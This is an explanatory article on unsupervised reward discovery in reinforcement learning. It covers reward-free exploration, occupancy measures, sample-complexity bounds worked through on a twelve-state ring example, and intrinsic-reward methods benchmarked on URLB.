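# Unsupervised reward discovery: collecting experience without a reward and optimising candidate rewards afterwards

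## Collecting experience first and choosing the reward later

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that follows each action, and a designer normally fixes the rule behind it before training begins. Unsupervised reward discovery turns that order round. The agent first explores its environment with no reward to maximise and stores what happened. Only then does someone name a reward, or several hundred, and the agent computes from the stored record how to behave under each. (The phrase "reward discovery" has a second use, for the automated search for a reward function that speeds up training or raises a fixed score, which is the subject of *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) and of Huang, Cao and colleagues' *READY* (2026) and is a different aim.)

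### The ordinary loop, and the change to it

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a) with values between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ below 1. At step t the agent observes the state sₜ, picks an action aₜ and receives the reward r(sₜ, aₜ). The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

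The return of a run is its discounted total reward, r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … . A policy's value function V(s) is the expected return from state s. Its Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. With γ = 0.9, a reward loses half its weight in about seven steps. No policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon, which is 10 in this case. Much of the theory instead uses MDPs in which an episode stops after H steps and the return is the undiscounted sum of rewards. In both kinds of MDP, a policy is ε-optimal if its expected return is within ε of the best achievable.

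In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward both scores the policy and guides the agent's next choices, so the agent has to keep weighing actions that have earned reward against actions it has not tried. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) splits this process into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent plays K episodes, choosing a policy before each one and observing states but no reward. This produces a dataset of states, actions and the states that followed. In the planning phase, the agent receives a reward function, possibly one that an adversary designed, and must compute a near-optimal policy from the dataset alone. The method's efficiency is measured by K, the number of episodes it needs.

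The planning phase is a case of offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from stored data with no further contact with the environment. Most offline work uses records that someone else collected, such as a hospital's, and is limited to what they contain. A dataset's coverage is how well it represents everything that some policy could reach. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts offline learners, which inherit their coverage, with reward-free explorers, which have to build it by exploring.

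### Return is occupancy times reward

Why should data gathered for no purpose in particular serve every purpose later? The answer is a short piece of algebra. Fix a policy and a starting point, and write the expected return as a sum over time steps and over everything the agent might be doing at each:

E[return] = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) · r(s, a)

The reward r(s, a) does not depend on t, so the two sums can change places. Now collect everything except the reward into one quantity, the occupancy measure, which is the discounted share of time that the policy spends taking action a in state s:

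d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. What is left is

E[return] = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ,ₐ d(s, a) · r(s, a)

*Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) uses this identity for rewards that depend only on the state. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) gives the version for episodes of H steps, where the occupancy is the probability of being at (s, a) at step h and the identity has no factor in front.

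The occupancy d depends on the policy and the transition probabilities, not on the reward. So an agent that has estimated the transition probabilities from its dataset can compute the occupancy of any policy. It can then score that policy on any new reward by multiplying occupancies by rewards and summing, without collecting more data.

The identity is linear in the reward only while the policy stays fixed. The best achievable return is a maximum over policies, and the maximum for the sum of two rewards can be much lower than the sum of their separate maxima, so each new reward requires planning again. The planning problem still has a simple structure. Ridel and Cohen note that the possible occupancies form a convex set, defined by the condition that the probability of arriving in a state at one step equals the probability of acting from it at the next. Each member of the set gives a policy,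 found by dividing the occupancy of each action in a state by the total for that state. Changing the reward does not change the set, only which member has the highest return.

### A ring of twelve states

A small example makes all this checkable by hand. Twelve states, numbered 0 to 11, are arranged in a circle. The action *right* adds one to the state and *left* subtracts one, wrapping around between 11 and 0. Moves never fail, the agent cannot stand still, it starts in state 0, and γ = 0.9. "Goal 3" is the reward that gives 1 for any move into state 3 and 0 for everything else, and the other goals are defined the same way. Touati and Ollivier (2021) use a similar cycle of k states, with a third action for staying put, in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*.

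The policy that always moves right has an occupancy of 0.139 for moving right in state 0. This falls by a tenth with each state further round, to 0.113 in state 2 and 0.060 in state 8. Entering state 3 means moving right from state 2, so the return for goal 3 is 0.113 divided by 0.1, or 1.13. The return for goal 9 is 0.60. If a reward pays 1 at state 3 and one half at state 9, the return is 1.13 + 0.30 = 1.43, and we can calculate it without running the policy again.

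The best policy for goal 3 does better than 1.13. It goes right three times and then steps on and off the goal, collecting a reward every second step, for a return of 4.26. By symmetry, the best return for goal 9 is also 4.26. If both goals give a reward, the best return is still 4.26 rather than the sum, 8.53, because an agent that starts on an even number can enter an odd one only every other step.

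Suppose the agent explored in two short episodes, one from state 2 and one from state 11, and stored six transitions. Relabelling means computing a new reward for each stored transition, which here requires only the third column.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward under goal 3 | Reward under goal 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | right | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | left | 3 | 1 | 0 |
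| 11 | left | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | left | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | right | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The same six rows produce a different plan for each goal. In planning, each row's value is its reward plus 0.9 times the best value among rows that start in its next state, and this calculation is repeated until the values stop changing. Under goal 3, the first three rows have values of 5.26, 4.74 and 5.26, and the last three are zero. Under goal 9, the first three are zero and the last three are 4.74, 5.26 and 4.74.

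The stored transitions cannot produce a useful third column of labels for goal 6, because none of them enters state 6 and every label would be zero. Counting the non-zero labels before training is an easy way to catch this problem. The goal 3 column has a problem that is harder to detect. State 11 is four steps from state 3, but no chain of stored transitions links them, so the calculation gives state 11 a value of zero without warning. A person would fill the gap by guessing that the ring continues. A table of values does not extrapolate in this way, and a neural network may extrapolate incorrectly.

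Relabelling also requires a reward that can be computed from what the agent stored. If the reward depends on a motor's temperature and nobody logged temperatures, the old data is useless for it. A reward that has no formula and comes only as feedback from the environment is less of a problem in theory. Jin and colleagues point out that an agent that explores well visits every important state and action often enough to learn the reward too, provided the environment supplies it.

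### What "candidate rewards" can mean

The meaning of policies for "many rewards" varies widely between papers on the subject. In the strongest sense, the candidates are all possible reward functions. Jin and colleagues study this setting, called reward-free exploration, in which one dataset must be good enough for every reward at once, including rewards chosen after seeing the results for earlier ones. On the ring, a reward for entering each state is a list of twelve numbers between 0 and 1, and any such list may be chosen.

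Ridel and Cohen use the term reward-agnostic exploration for the case where the later reward comes from a list of limited size. The agent knows the list while it explores, but not which reward it will face. The twelve single-goal rewards on the ring are such a list. Restricting the reward in this way cuts the amount of data needed by a factor equal to the number of states.

Another option is a parametric family, in which a few numbers specify each reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual choice, which is to compute a short list of features from each transition and make the reward a weighted sum of them. The family is infinite, but the features determine which rewards it contains. If the ring has two features, the horizontal and vertical position of a state on the circle, the weighted sums include "prefer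 the upper half" and every rotated version of it, but not goal 3, which rewards entering only one state. Twelve features, one marking each state, would cover every reward that depends only on the state entered, but Touati and Ollivier object that this approach needs infinitely many features when the states are continuous.

The fourth meaning is a probability distribution over rewards, or reward prior. Ollivier's objective is the expected return when a reward is drawn from the prior and the agent runs the policy selected for it. A high average doesn't guarantee a good policy for any particular reward. Suppose the goal on the ring and the starting state are both drawn at random, and an agent has perfect policies for eleven goals but a policy for goal 6 that never gets there. It scores 92 per cent of the best possible average, but fails by the standard of reward-free exploration. The designer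 also usually has to guess the prior, because they don't know which tasks will come up.

The first reading is feasible in a small environment, even though there are infinitely many rewards. Whatever the reward, a finite discounted MDP has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The ring has only 2¹² = 4,096 such policies, so one could store them all. With a hundred states and two actions, there are more than 10³⁰, which is why the choice of candidates matters in practice.

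A candidate reward is different from an intrinsic reward, which an agent computes for itself during exploration, such as a bonus for entering states it has rarely seen. In Ridel and Cohen's set-up, the intrinsic reward for an episode depends only on the data from earlier episodes, so it changes as the data grows, and it is no longer needed once collection ends. A candidate reward stays fixed while a policy is computed for it, and describes behaviour that somebody might want. The same formula can be used for both. Jin and colleagues train their exploration policies on rewards that give 1 for being in a particular state at a particular step, which is almost the same as a goal on the ring. They use these rewards to get the agent to that state so that it can record what happens next.

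### Why put the reward off

Jin and colleagues give two practical reasons for collecting experience before choosing a reward. One is that designers seldom get a reward right the first time. They write one, train, dislike the behaviour and adjust, and if each adjustment means collecting new data, most of the experience is wasted. The other is that many tasks can share one environment. A robot arm obeys the same physics whether it is stacking or sorting, so data about the physics is useful for both. Ridel and Cohen add cases where feedback is expensive or unavailable during data collection, such as scientific experiments and personalised medicine.

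These are good reasons only when the reward is undecided. Covering every possibility takes more work than learning one known task, and Touati and Ollivier concede that policies prepared for all rewards may not be the best available for any given one. A team with a single settled objective should train on it directly.

This approach has five steps. First, the agent collects data without a reward. Second, someone chooses the candidate rewards, though a finite list can be chosen before collection. Third, an algorithm computes the policies, either one for each candidate or a whole family together. Fourth, when the wanted reward becomes known, whether as a formula, a goal state or a handful of scored examples, someone identifies the policy that fits it. Fifth, someone tests that policy in the environment, ideally comparing it with an agent trained on the wanted reward from the start.

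## How many trajectories are enough

When an agent explores without a reward, there is no score that levels off once it has seen enough, so researchers must fix the amount of data in advance or find another test for stopping. Theorists have worked out how many trajectories (records of single episodes) an agent must collect before a planner can, with high probability, compute an ε-optimal policy for every candidate reward. Most of the results are for tabular MDPs, which have finite numbers of states (S) and actions (A), and in which data about one state gives no information about another. Episodes last H steps, and the transition probabilities may change from one step to the next, so the agent has to learn about S × A × H combinations of state, action and step.

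### Reaching every state on purpose

The algorithm of Jin and colleagues sends the agent to each state in turn. It has six stages:

1. Choose a state s and a step h, and reward only being in s at step h, so that a policy's return is the probability that it gets there on time.
2. Train on this reward for N₀ episodes with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and keep all N₀ policies that it played. Change each of them so that it acts at random when it is in s at step h.
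3. Repeat for every state and every step, and put all the policies into one pool.
4. Draw a policy from the pool at random, play one episode with it and store the trajectory. Do this N times.
5. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting. If the agent took action a in state s at step h on 50 occasions and landed in s′ on 20 of them, the estimate is 0.4.
6. For each reward that someone names, compute the best policy in the estimated model, for instance by working back from the last step.

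On the ring of twelve states, the policies for "state 3 at step 4" learn to go right three times and then pick a direction at random. The dataset contains only the N trajectories from the fourth stage, since the episodes in the first three stages only train the policies.

Some of these targets are impossible to reach. After two moves on the ring, an agent that started in state 0 can only be in state 10, 0 or 2, so no policy can reach state 5 at that step. Other targets can be reached, but only with very low probability. Jin and colleagues call a state δ-significant at step h if at least one policy reaches it at that step with probability δ or more, and their guarantee covers only δ-significant states.

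States that every policy rarely reaches can safely be left out, because a whole episode of H steps can earn at most H. If every policy reaches a state at a given step with probability below δ, leaving out that pair of state and step changes the expected return by less than δH. With S states there are at most S × H such pairs, so leaving them all out changes the return by less than δSH². Jin and colleagues set δ to ε/(2SH²), which keeps the total below ε/2. With 100 states, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 5 × 10⁻⁶, or one visit in 200,000 episodes under the policy most likely to reach the state.

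This argument depends on the reward being at most 1 per step. Suppose a designer wants to penalise a rare accident a million times as heavily as a routine failure. Scaling that reward to fit between 0 and 1 shrinks everything else a million-fold, so ε has to shrink too, and states that were negligible become significant.

### Why one dataset serves every reward

Jin and colleagues prove a coverage guarantee for the significant states. For any policy and any action in a significant state, the probability that the policy reaches that state and takes that action at step h is at most 2SAH times the probability that a stored trajectory does.

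The factor 1/(2SAH) is the product of three terms that come from how the pool is built. A share 1/(SH) of the policies were trained to reach this state at this step. If N₀ is large enough, they get there on average at least half as often as the best possible policy. Once there, they choose each action with probability 1/A. The policies are trained with EULER, whose error shrinks when the target is hard to reach, so N₀ only has to grow in proportion to 1/δ. If the error were the same size for every target, N₀ would have to grow as 1/δ².

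The next step relates visits to returns. For a fixed policy and reward, the difference between the policy's return in the estimated model and its true return is a sum over the H steps. The reward terms cancel because both models use the same reward, so each term in the sum is the error in predicting the average value of the next state, averaged over the states that the policy visits. Values lie between 0 and H, and the proof uses no other property of them.

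Averaged over the dataset, the squared prediction error is about H²S/N, for all possible value functions at once and for any rule that picks one action per state. The coverage guarantee converts an average over the dataset into an average over any policy's visits, at the price of a factor 2SAH. Taking the square root and adding up H steps gives

error in return ≤ about H · √(2SAH · H²S/N)

which falls to ε when N is about S²AH⁵/ε², ignoring constants. The planner picks the policy that looks best in the estimated model, so it can lose at most this error twice over, plus any error of its own. A designer can therefore go on trying new rewards, including ones inferred from people's answers after exploration has ended, without collecting more data.

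### A single policy that covers everything

The pool is a clumsy way to explore. One policy can do the job, and the proof takes two lines. Write mₕ(s, a) for the exploring policy's occupancy at step h. Ridel and Cohen choose the policy that maximises

Σ log mₕ(s, a)

over all states, actions and steps, leaving aside those that cannot be reached. The logarithm plunges as any one occupancy approaches zero, so the best policy neglects nothing. At the maximum, shifting a little probability towards some other policy, with occupancy dₕ, cannot increase the sum. Its rate of change, Σ (dₕ − mₕ)/mₕ, is therefore zero or negative. Since mₕ/mₕ is 1 in each of the SAH terms, it follows that

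Σ dₕ(s, a) / mₕ(s, a) ≤ SAH for every policy.

This guarantee is much stronger than the pool's because it limits the sum of the ratios rather than each ratio separately. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) turn it into a bound on the return in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. For one fixed reward, the error at each (s, a) is roughly the spread of the next state's value divided by the square root of the number of visits. Along the best policy's path, these errors add up to at most about H · √(SAH/N). The factor H appears because the variances along a trajectory add up to the variance of the return, which cannot exceed H². Setting the total to ε gives N ≈ SAH³/ε², which has one fewer factor of S and two fewer factors of H than before.

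Computing m requires the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know yet. Li and colleagues estimate them one step at a time, working forward from the start of the episode. They then build the exploring policy by repeatedly adding whichever policy visits the most neglected places. Their estimate ignores an action in a given state until the agent has tried it there on the order of S³A³H³ times, which is safe but requires a very large amount of data. Ridel and Cohen use a single continuous run in which the intrinsic reward for a visit is 1/(c + n), where n counts earlier visits to the same place and c is a constant. Their exploring policy is the average of all the policies played in that run. Another approach is to maximise the entropy of the state visits, but Jin and colleagues analysed one such algorithm and found that the data it needed grew as S⁵.

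### What a short list of rewards saves

Li and colleagues did their calculation for one fixed reward. Covering all rewards at once requires S times as many trajectories, and a small case shows why.

Suppose an action leads to any of 100 states with equal probability, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. Each state has turned up 100 times, give or take 10. If a value function, fixed in advance, assigns 10 to half of the states and 0 to the rest, the true average value of the next state is 5. The estimate from the agent's counts is typically off by about 0.04, because overcounts and undercounts mostly cancel.

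If someone chooses the value function after looking at the counts, the errors from different states need not cancel. Assigning 10 to every state that turned up too often and 0 to every state that turned up too seldom makes the estimate too high by about 0.4. That error is ten times as large as with a value function chosen beforehand, and the factor of ten is the square root of the number of states. Since errors shrink with the square root of the number of visits, bringing the error back down takes 100 times as many visits.

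With a finite list of m rewards, there are m chances of an unlucky coincidence, and guarding against all of them multiplies the data needed by only about log m. But Li and colleagues require the rewards to be independent of the data. A designer who revises the reward after seeing a policy is no longer choosing from a finite list, unless every possible revision was on it beforehand. Such revision is one of the main reasons for postponing the reward, and it falls under the guarantee that requires more data.

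### The bounds since 2020

Later work removed most of the excess from the first bound. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) eliminated the separate training runs. Its agent uses only visit counts and estimated transitions to compute an upper limit on the error in its estimated returns, for every policy and every reward. It then steers towards where this limit is largest, and stops when the limit at the starting state drops to ε/2. This is more practical than a fixed N because a limit still above ε/2 shows that exploration is unfinished.

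In *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020) changed the exploration bonus, the part of the limit that depends on the number of visits n. Their bonus shrinks as 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n, so the agent moves on from familiar places sooner, and the bound improves by a factor of H. For finite lists of candidate rewards, Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) gave the first bound with a single factor of S in *Task-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. Li and colleagues then reduced its H⁵ to H³, the lowest power possible even when the agent knows the reward from the start.

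There is also a lower bound on the number of trajectories any algorithm needs to handle arbitrary rewards. Jin and colleagues construct an environment in which a branching path leads to many junctions. Every action at a junction leads to one of the same set of end states, all nearly equally likely, and the agent only has to learn the small differences in probability. A reward can favour any junction and any selection of end states, so an agent that must be ready for every reward has to learn these differences at all the junctions. This takes S²AH²/ε² trajectories when the transition probabilities stay the same throughout the episode.

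Ridel and Cohen let the agent wait at the start and let the transition probabilities change with time. The best time to leave then also depends on the reward, so there are about H times as many deviations to learn, and the lower bound rises to S²AH³/ε². Ménard and colleagues had already proved a matching upper bound, so the number of trajectories needed for arbitrary rewards in a tabular MDP is known up to logarithmic factors.

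The last column of the table gives each bound for S = 100, A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, which is 1 per cent of the highest possible return. All entries leave out constants and logarithms, and they include a second term where Ridel and Cohen list one.

| Work | Rewards | Trajectories | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | any | S²AH⁵/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε | 4 × 10¹¹ + 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | any | S²AH⁴/ε² | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
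| Ménard and colleagues | any | S²AH³/ε² | 4 × 10⁹ |
| Zhang, Ma and Singla | finite list | SAH⁵/ε² | 4 × 10⁹ |
| Li and colleagues | finite list | SAH³/ε² + S⁴A⁴H⁶/ε | 4 × 10⁷ + 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Ridel and Cohen | finite list | SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε | 4 × 10⁷ + 4 × 10⁹ |
| Ridel and Cohen, lower bound | any | S²AH³/ε² | 4 × 10⁹ |

The figure of 4 × 10⁹ trajectories for arbitrary rewards comes from multiplying the environment's S²AH = 400,000 unknown transition probabilities by (H/ε)² = 10,000 trajectories for each. A finite list of rewards needs 10,000 trajectories for each of the 4,000 combinations of state, action and step, or 4 × 10⁷ in total. Based on the leading terms alone, the finite list needs a hundredth as many trajectories.

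The second terms count the trajectories the agent needs to learn how to explore, before it collects the data that it will plan with. They are called lower-order because they grow as 1/ε while the leading terms grow as 1/ε², so they become negligible by comparison when ε is small enough. In the example, ε is not small enough. Ridel and Cohen's second term is S²AH⁴/ε = 10⁴ × 4 × 10⁴ / 0.1 = 4 × 10⁹, which equals the bound for preparing for every possible reward. By these bounds, knowing that the reward will come from a short list does not reduce the number of trajectories needed.

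Arbitrary rewards require S/(1 + SHε) times as many trajectories as a finite list. This ratio is about 1 at ε = 0.1, 9 at ε = 0.01 and 50 at ε = 0.001. A finite list therefore starts to need fewer trajectories when ε falls below 1/H, but most of the full factor of 100 appears only below about ε = 1/(SH) = 0.001. At that value, a finite list still requires 8 × 10¹¹ trajectories. In the bound of Li and colleagues, the second term dominates until ε falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

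Better algorithms might need fewer trajectories. The lower bound for a finite list of rewards is SAH³/ε², or 4 × 10⁷ in the example, and Ridel and Cohen acknowledge that the gap at moderate accuracy remains open.

### When features replace states

A table of states is hopeless for anything large, so theorists also study environments in which similar states behave similarly. In a linear MDP, every transition probability, and not only every reward, is a weighted sum of d known features φ(s, a) of the state and action:

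P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′) and r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ

The agent knows φ but has to learn μ, and the number of trajectories it needs no longer depends on the number of states. In *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) give an algorithm that prepares for every linear reward with about d²H⁵/ε² trajectories, once ε is small. It extends the idea of significant states to directions in feature space, which it sorts by how easily any policy can reach them. Each time the chance of reaching a direction halves, the algorithm allows twice the uncertainty there. They also prove that an agent that knows its one reward from the start still needs at least d²H²/ε² trajectories in the worst case, so postponing the reward raises the worst-case number by at most a power of H.

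This is consistent with the factor of S in the tabular case, even though a tabular MDP is a linear MDP with one feature for each state and action (d = SA), because the two results are about different worst cases. Wagenmaker and colleagues get their lower bound from a problem in which the agent may choose any direction on a d-dimensional sphere. Each choice gives a little information about all d unknown numbers. After K tries, spread evenly, the squared error in each number is about d/K, and the d squared errors add up to about d²/K. Finding the best direction therefore takes d²/ε² tries even for one known reward.

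A problem like this can't arise in a tabular MDP, because trying an action in one state gives information only about that state and action. With d = SA, optimising for one known reward in a tabular MDP takes about d/ε² trajectories, and preparing for all rewards takes S²A/ε², which is still less than d²/ε². So the gap closes in linear MDPs because the single-reward problem is harder there, while preparing for every reward is no easier. In the example, where d = 400, the linear bound gives 1.6 × 10¹² trajectories, four hundred times the tabular figure.

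*Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) goes beyond linear functions. Its algorithm, GFA-RFE, learns values with any chosen class of functions and needs about H⁴d²/ε² trajectories. Here d measures the richness of the class, partly by how long functions that match on everything seen so far can keep differing on the next observation. The algorithm also uses this difference as its intrinsic reward. The theorem requires the class to be complete, meaning that for any reward and any values of the next states, it contains a function that gives the exact expected result of every action.

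### How far this applies to neural networks

The constants alone make these formulas unsuitable for estimating how much data a neural network needs. Ménard and colleagues, unusually, state theirs in full. For the example above, with a 10 per cent chance of failure, their theorem guarantees that the agent will stop within about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ trajectories, rather than 4 × 10⁹. In practice the agent may stop much earlier.

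The bounds are also for the worst environment of a given size. On the ring, whose transitions do not change with time, the formula S²AH²/ε² gives about 4 million trajectories for 12-step episodes and ε = 0.1. An agent that knows in advance that moves never fail needs only two trajectories, one going right all the way round and one going left.

A neural network also breaks the assumptions behind the results for large environments. Steier warns that applying linear-MDP bounds to arbitrary features from a deep network can produce false confidence. To check the features, Steier suggests fitting value functions to data from a random policy, then measuring on held-out data how much each value differs from the reward plus the predicted value of the next state. If the discrepancy grows with the horizon, the features are inadequate and the bound does not apply. Passing this check does not prove completeness,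 which Steier notes can rarely be verified.

The reasoning behind the bounds is more useful than the numbers. Once ε is small, halving it takes about four times the data. The effort spent on a state should depend on how easily some policy can reach it, so exploration shouldn't aim to cover all states equally. Rewards fixed before seeing the data are safer than rewards adjusted afterwards, because a planner can exploit chance patterns in the sample. These points also apply outside tabular settings, although the bounds don't guarantee them for neural networks.

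There is some evidence on whether a method with a better theorem explores better in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested a neural version of GFA-RFE on two simulated robots, a walker and a quadruped, with four tasks each. They replaced the theoretical measure of disagreement, which is too hard to compute, with the variance among several networks' value estimates, so the theorem doesn't cover the program they ran. Each method explored without a reward, and the researchers then labelled its data for each task and trained offline. Averaged over eight runs, GFA-RFE scored highest on one of the eight tasks. Disagreement, an older exploration signal that measures how much several networks differ in predicting the next state, scored highest on six, though on some tasks the two were nearly level (340 against 339 for making the walker run).

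## Exploring without a reward in large environments

The algorithms for tabular MDPs use visit counts to decide where to explore. A walking robot's state is a list of joint angles and speeds, and the robot almost never returns to exactly the same one, so nearly every count is zero or one. The agent needs another measure of how new a state is, which then serves as the intrinsic reward. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats et al., 2021) sorts the common measures into three families, based on the errors in the agent's predictions, the spread of the states it has visited, and the variety of skills it has learned.

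### Substitutes for a visit count

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) belongs to the first family. It trains a network g to predict the next state from the current state and action, and the intrinsic reward is the squared error:

r = ‖g(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖²

Here s is the state itself or, if the agent sees through a camera, a short code that another network computes from the image. An agent usually predicts badly where it has seldom been, but chance events cause errors too. Suppose state 6 on the ring of twelve states has a lamp that is randomly on (1) or off (0) at each step. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the average reward for looking at the lamp never drops below 0.25. Moves on the ring never fail, so the rewards everywhere else fall to zero and the agent keeps returning to the lamp. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

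Disagreement avoids this problem by rewarding the variance among several networks' predictions instead of their error. Early in training, five networks might predict 0.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4 for the lamp, which gives a variance of 0.076. After many visits they all predict about 0.5 and the variance is close to zero, even though every prediction is still wrong. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) uses the expected surprise of the next state minus the part that learning cannot remove, which leaves no reward for the lamp once the agent knows its odds.

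Random network distillation (RND) trains a network to copy the output of a second network whose random weights never change. The agent's reward is the copying error, which is larger on unfamiliar kinds of state. Laskin and colleagues warn that noise can distract RND as well. All these rewards fade as the agent learns about a place, whether or not it has collected enough data there for a later task.

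Active pre-training (APT), from the second family, rewards distance from other stored states:

r = Σⱼ log ‖sₜ − sⱼ‖

The sum runs over the K nearest states in a random sample of the data. Large distances between neighbours mean that the data is widely spread, or has high entropy. Suppose the sample contains the positions 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 4.0 along a track, and K = 2. A visit to 1.2 gives a reward of log 0.1 + log 0.1 = −4.6, while a visit to 3.0 gives log 1.0 + log 1.7 = 0.5. The method's weakness is that it depends on how distance is measured. Switching one part of the state from metres to centimetres changes which states look new, and with camera images the distances depend entirely on the network that encodes them. A single policy may also struggle to cover a large space, so *K-Myriad* (2026) trains many policies in parallel to maximise the entropy of all their states together.

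DIAYN, short for "diversity is all you need", represents the third family. It draws a skill number w at random and lets the policy's actions depend on it. A second network q, the discriminator, tries to guess the skill from the state, and the agent earns

r = log q(w | s) + constant

With 16 skills and log 16 as the constant, the reward is 0 in a state that gives no clue to the skill, and 2.67 in one where the discriminator assigns the right skill a probability of 0.9. Such skills can later serve as candidate rewards, but they don't have to go far to be recognisable. On the ring, one skill could step back and forth between states 1 and 2 while another does the same between 11 and 10. After the first move the discriminator can tell them apart perfectly, so neither skill earns more by visiting the other seven states.

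Laskin and colleagues suspect that something similar happens with simulated robots, where the easiest skills to tell apart are different ways of lying on the floor. Some popular test environments hide this problem by ending an episode when the robot falls, which amounts to a hint that it should stay upright.

### The 2021 benchmark and its near-solution

The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB), which Laskin and colleagues released in 2021, gave these methods a common test. An agent first explores for up to 2 million steps without a reward, then trains for 100,000 steps with a task's reward. The twelve tasks use three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker (stand, walk, run, flip), a quadruped (stand, walk, run, jump) and a Jaco robot arm, which has to reach four different positions. Laskin and colleagues compared eight methods, using the same learning algorithm and ten random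 seeds for each, and gave the agent either the exact state or camera images.

URLB's second phase is not the planning phase of reward-free exploration. The agent throws away its stored data, keeps the weights of its networks and continues training them, so the benchmark measures how good a starting point the weights are. (A later benchmark, ExORL, tests the data instead.)

The best methods reached 40 to 70 per cent of the score of an agent trained on the task for 2 million steps, and skill methods did worst overall. When the agent observed the exact state, starting from random weights often worked just as well as pre-training. Scores varied widely between methods. On the quadruped's walking task, an agent without pre-training scored 229, one pre-trained with RND scored 826 and one pre-trained with ICM scored 143. Pre-training was less effective when the agent observed images, particularly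 with methods that depend on distances. On the walker's walking task, APT scored 759 from states but 35 from images, while an agent without pre-training scored 141 from images.

More exploration did not reliably help either. When the methods were grouped by family, performance stayed flat or fell with longer pre-training in 9 of 18 comparisons. With Disagreement, the arm's score for reaching the bottom right position fell from 179 after 100,000 steps of exploration to 122 after 2 million. The score with no pre-training was 117.

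A year later, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) came close to solving the image version. Its agent learns a world model, a network that predicts the outcomes of actions, and then practises on the model's predictions. The scores below are percentages of an expert's score, averaged over the twelve tasks.

| Agent | World model | Explores first | Score |
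|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | no | no | 17.7 |
| DreamerV2 | yes | no | 28.2 |
| Disagreement | no | yes | 39.0 |
| Plan2Explore | yes | yes | 76.6 |
| Rajeswar and colleagues | yes | yes | 93.6 |

Plan2Explore adapts Disagreement to world models, so the third and fourth rows use nearly the same exploration signal. The world model adds about 10 points for an agent that has not explored and about 38 for one that has. This fits the algebra of the occupancy measure, in which a new reward changes the values but not the transition probabilities. Rajeswar and colleagues found the same when they tested which parts of the agent to keep. Keeping the world model helped most, while keeping the critic, which had learned to predict intrinsic rewards, always hurt. Starting from the exploring policy helped the walker and the quadruped but hurt the arm, which earns a reward only near its target.

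Some results were weaker than the average, such as the walker's running score of 596 against the expert's 796. Rajeswar and colleagues also point out that URLB barely changes the environment between its two phases, which favours world models.

### Finding states and still visiting them later

An agent can discover the whole of an environment and still end up with a policy that visits only a corner of it. With RND, the reward in a new room fades as the network learns about the room, so the policy moves on to the next one. Later the network forgets the first room, the reward there rises and the cycle starts again. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, observed this kind of behaviour in several methods. Their own algorithm, ROVER, has a fixed objective instead. In a finite environment, it looks for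 the policy that minimises

Σ d(s)²

where d(s) is the policy's occupancy of state s. With N states the sum can't fall below 1/N, which it reaches when the policy divides its time equally. The inverse of the sum works as an effective number of states. On the ring, with γ = 0.9, a policy that steps back and forth between states 0 and 1 has a sum of 0.50, or 2 effective states. Choosing left or right by coin toss gives 0.126, or 7.9 states, and always moving right gives 0.094, or 10.6.

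When states are continuous, ROVER penalises time spent in similar states, with similarity learned from the data. It fits a linear model of the transitions between learned features, computes a policy's occupancy from the model by inverting a matrix, and adjusts the policy.

Where the model has no data, it assigns almost no probability to any state, so visiting unknown territory adds almost no predicted occupancy and appears to carry no penalty. ROVER sends the missing probability to an artificial sink state with an adjustable penalty. A low penalty encourages the agent to explore unknown territory, and a high one keeps it on familiar ground. Pratticò and colleagues tested this by training the model on only the most recent batch of data. The policy oscillated between the first few rooms without the sink, but spread into new rooms and kept visiting the old ones when the sink was added.

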